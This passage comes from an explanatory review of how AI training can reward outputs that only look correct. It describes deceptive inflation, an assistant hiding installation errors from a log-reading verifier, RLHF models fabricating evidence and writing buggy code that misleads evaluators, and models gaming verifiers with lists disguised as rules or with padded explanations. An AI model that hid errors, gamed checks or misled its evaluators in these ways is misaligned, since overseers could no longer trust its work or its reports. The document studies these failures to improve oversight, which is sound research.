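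$$G_{\text{obs}}(\bar{s}) = \mathbb{E}_{\bar{s}' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(\bar{s}))}\big[G(\bar{s}')\big]$$

The apparent return of a sequence, $G_{\text{obs}}$, is the average true return, $G$, of the sequences that the person thinks might have happened. Standard reward learning assumes that people saw everything, so if each state always produces the same observation, unlimited comparisons recover $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, up to a constant. Training then favours the policy with the highest average apparent return, $J_{\text{obs}}$, over the one with the highest average true return, $J$. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

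Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the person overestimates a policy's sequences, and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

Suppose the best-looking policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower $J$ than the truly optimal policy. Its $E^+ - E^-$ must then be higher. Either the person overestimates it more, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, or the person underestimates it less, which they call *overjustification*. In the second case, the better impression comes from behaviour that lowers true reward.

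In one example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, software that lets programs use the graphics card. The verifier reads only the log. Installing both is worth 11, and stopping after the drivers is worth 1. A failed attempt brings the total to −4, or to −5 if the assistant also hides the error message. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. A log that ends after the drivers could mean that the assistant stopped there or that it hid a failure. If the verifier thinks these are equally likely, such a log appears to be worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-5) = -2$.

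| Behaviour after installing the drivers | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

A hidden failure looks like −2 and a visible one like −4, so training favours hiding errors until the person believes that more than five in six of these short logs conceal a failure. Once the assistant always hides errors, all of these logs conceal one. A perfect reasoner who knew the policy would therefore not be fooled. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true values coincide for such a person, but people who give feedback are rarely in that position.

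A person's suspicion can also lead training to favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and the person thinks 90% of short logs conceal a failure. Stopping is now the best choice, with a true value of 1, but the person values it at −4.4. Trying and logging the error has both a true and an apparent value of −2.5, so training favours an attempt that will probably fail. In another example, an assistant tries to prove that an installation worked by producing a long log that the person does not want. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

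If developers knew what people believed, they could correct for those beliefs when fitting the reward. In four small simulations, this correction produced the optimal policy three times, once partly by luck. It failed in the example above because a successful installation looks the same whether or not errors are hidden, so developers can learn only an average value for the two from comparisons.

### Evaluators misled by trained models

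Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human feedback makes errors harder for people to catch. They used two small, now old language models of about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

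Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training, and the researchers knew the correct verdict for each.

| Task and training reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Incorrect outputs accepted, before → after |
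|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward learned from general chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In the first row, the readers did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so neither group was putting in less effort.

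The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students missed bugs that were visible in the code, whereas readers of the wrong answers read the false evidence and trusted it.

The share of errors that people miss depends on the policy, so the correction for missed sequences has to be measured again whenever the policy changes. In the second row, a tester who measured $f$ on the untrained model would allow for a true risk of 1.9 times δ, but the right figure after training would be 3.4 times δ.

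When models trained on correct verdicts were wrong, they misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the effect. The rewards were proxies for approval, since the models never received feedback from these evaluators. Longer time limits or more expert evaluators might also have reduced the effect.

### Help for the evaluator

Later studies tested whether AI assistance helps people judge difficult claims. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was right most of the time but not always. In one study, 192 non-specialists discussed questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. People who first read arguments for both answers were more accurate when the model was wrong, but no more accurate overall. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident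 in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment with more encouraging results, in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Part of the benefit probably came from people knowing things the model did not. Someone who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest can outperform both without being able to catch the model's mistakes. That advantage shrinks as models learn more.

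How the assistant presents its help matters too. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied people checking facts in cases where an AI rater was unsure. They relied too heavily on the assistant when it gave its verdict along with its evidence or confidence. When it instead showed them a debate or a list of search results, they did about as well as without help, possibly because they ignored the help.

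In these debate studies, two AI systems usually argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated and about half of the judges started, by design, with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas questioning a single adviser did not help. A weighted vote of several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are real gains, but guessing between two statements would be right half the time. Accuracy on related questions also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the $p$-value was 1.0, so this is no evidence that the correction carries over.

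The results for AI judges conflict. In Carro and colleagues' main comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but may have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%. In an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges assigned particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

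Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters on the judges' verdicts. Their experiment therefore shows that debate can help people against a capable arguer, but not how long that help would last if training rewarded debaters for whatever persuaded the judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work on four oversight games. Debate did best at a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

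### A verifier as the training reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to check each output and set the reward, which avoids relying on judges who can get tired or be persuaded. The program is also called a verifier, but unlike the alignment verifier, it is not correct by definition. Its check is a proxy reward, and training selects policies for passing it.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a general rule that picks out the eastbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A simple verifier checks only that the rule labels the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains also passes. Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, sometimes gave such lists, some of them disguised as rules. Models without this training never gave them.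 GPT-5-mini gave them 0 times at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and 84 at the highest.

A stricter verifier renames the trains before checking the rule. The rule "carries a red car" still works, but a list of the old names fails. The researchers trained two copies of a model, changing only the verifier. The gap between the two scores widened during training with the simple verifier and stayed near zero with the strict one.

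Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe when training of this kind makes a policy worse. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct output, the share of correct outputs is $p(1-q)$, and it falls whenever

$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

where the dots denote rates of change. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the wrong share of accepted outputs rises from 10% to 35%, correct outputs fall from 54% to 52%. The developer sees only the rise from 60% to 80%. Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the training record alone can reveal the problem, because the record would be the same if every accepted output were correct. Someone has to check some accepted outputs independently.

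*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between a verifier's score and the true reward in a setting where the true reward can be computed exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model explained why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked an action, and a program calculated which features of the request had determined the decision. One flawed verifier checked only whether the features in the explanation were enough to determine the decision. Adding irrelevant features never lowers that score. After 150 training steps, the verifier gave the explanations an average score of 0.940, while their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three were responsible. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

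Some flawed verifiers did no harm. One that could not distinguish certain similar features still ranked most explanations correctly, and training with it improved the true score. Another checked only whether the model had stated the right decision. Almost every output soon passed, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Before training, the researchers estimated how often each verifier would prefer the worse of two explanations, and these estimates helped predict which kind of failure would follow. The harm from the padded explanations recurred in all ten replications, although its size varied.

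Stronger verifiers help in less artificial tasks. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions, with an AI verifier giving each answer credit for the criteria it judged the answer to meet. A panel of three stronger models, which took no part in training, checked those judgements. On the medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

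The problem remained even when a stronger verifier checked the criteria accurately during training. Judges using the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct and less concise, and the criteria mostly rewarded answers for what they included.

Debate can also slow this decline when it is part of training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's judgement as the reward. The reward rose while accuracy improved and then fell. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. The critic needed a word limit because without one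 it learned to win almost every time by writing at length.

### Keeping a verifier out of training

A developer can also hold a verifier back and use it only to test finished policies. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the benefit with a calculation. Suppose one training method in ten produces an aligned policy, and a test passes 90% of aligned policies and 10% of misaligned ones. A developer who tries methods at random until a policy passes has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. If training instead penalises failing the test, and a small change would let a misaligned policy pass, training will probably make that change, and the chance of alignment will stay at about 10%.

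The 50% figure depends on the methods succeeding or failing independently, as a commenter on the post points out. At the other extreme, suppose there is a 10% chance that every method works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first policy passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance that the second is aligned is 10%. If the first two fail and the third passes, the chance that the third is aligned is about 1%. A developer who keeps trying until a policy passes should therefore count the earlier failures as evidence that it is misaligned.

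Held-out checks do expose problems that don't show up in training scores. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the weak verifier, its performance on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its training score was highest at or near the end. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents one set of tests to work with and hides another. Across 30 large programming tasks, high scores on the visible tests could greatly overstate how well the software met its specification, especially on longer tasks.

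A verifier kept out of training can still be misled if it makes the same mistakes as the one used in training. Wen and colleagues' evaluators took no part in training, but the rewards had weaknesses similar to theirs. Mahmoud and colleagues found that different types of failure, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, occurred in nearly the same proportions for their strong and weak verifiers. A good held-out verifier therefore has to make different mistakes from the training verifier, as well as fewer.

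*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, notes that training a policy against a verifier changes the data the verifier later receives, so its published error rates may no longer apply.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that some proxies are more useful in training and others are more useful when held back for testing. The check that renames the trains belongs in training, because a policy cannot pass it by listing names and training on it removed the shortcut. If a policy can satisfy a detector with a superficial change, the detector is better kept for testing.

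### Recognising only catastrophes

One reply to these difficulties is that a catastrophe constraint only requires a person to recognise disasters, while the reward ranks the other outcomes. The person can also reject anything unclear, although this can lead the policy to waste effort on showing that its outputs are safe. The policy learns nothing from a check that every output passes, but this does not matter because it still learns from the reward.

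The reply works well for the driverless fleet, because cars that lock out their passengers are easy to spot. A collision is even easier to spot, because it happens at a definite moment and the simulator can record it without relying on the car's report. Catastrophes should generally be easier to recognise than quality when the harm is sudden, needs no expertise to understand and leaves a record the system cannot alter.

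Other catastrophes begin with changes that look harmless or even beneficial. A person reviewing the electricity-grid program would have to understand what its looser safety thresholds allowed, even as outages fell. A software flaw that could shut down a hospital is dangerous before anyone exploits it, but finding it is the kind of task that Wen and colleagues' programmers failed nearly half the time after training.

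The chatbot's effect would be even harder to recognise from any one sequence. Suppose it lowered users' intelligence by a quarter of an IQ point a year. IQ scores have a standard deviation of about 15 points, so nobody could detect the change by watching one person for a year. A randomised comparison of people with and without the chatbot could detect it, but each group would need about 29,000 people for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. Someone would also have to think of measuring intelligence, and the trial would expose real people to the harm.
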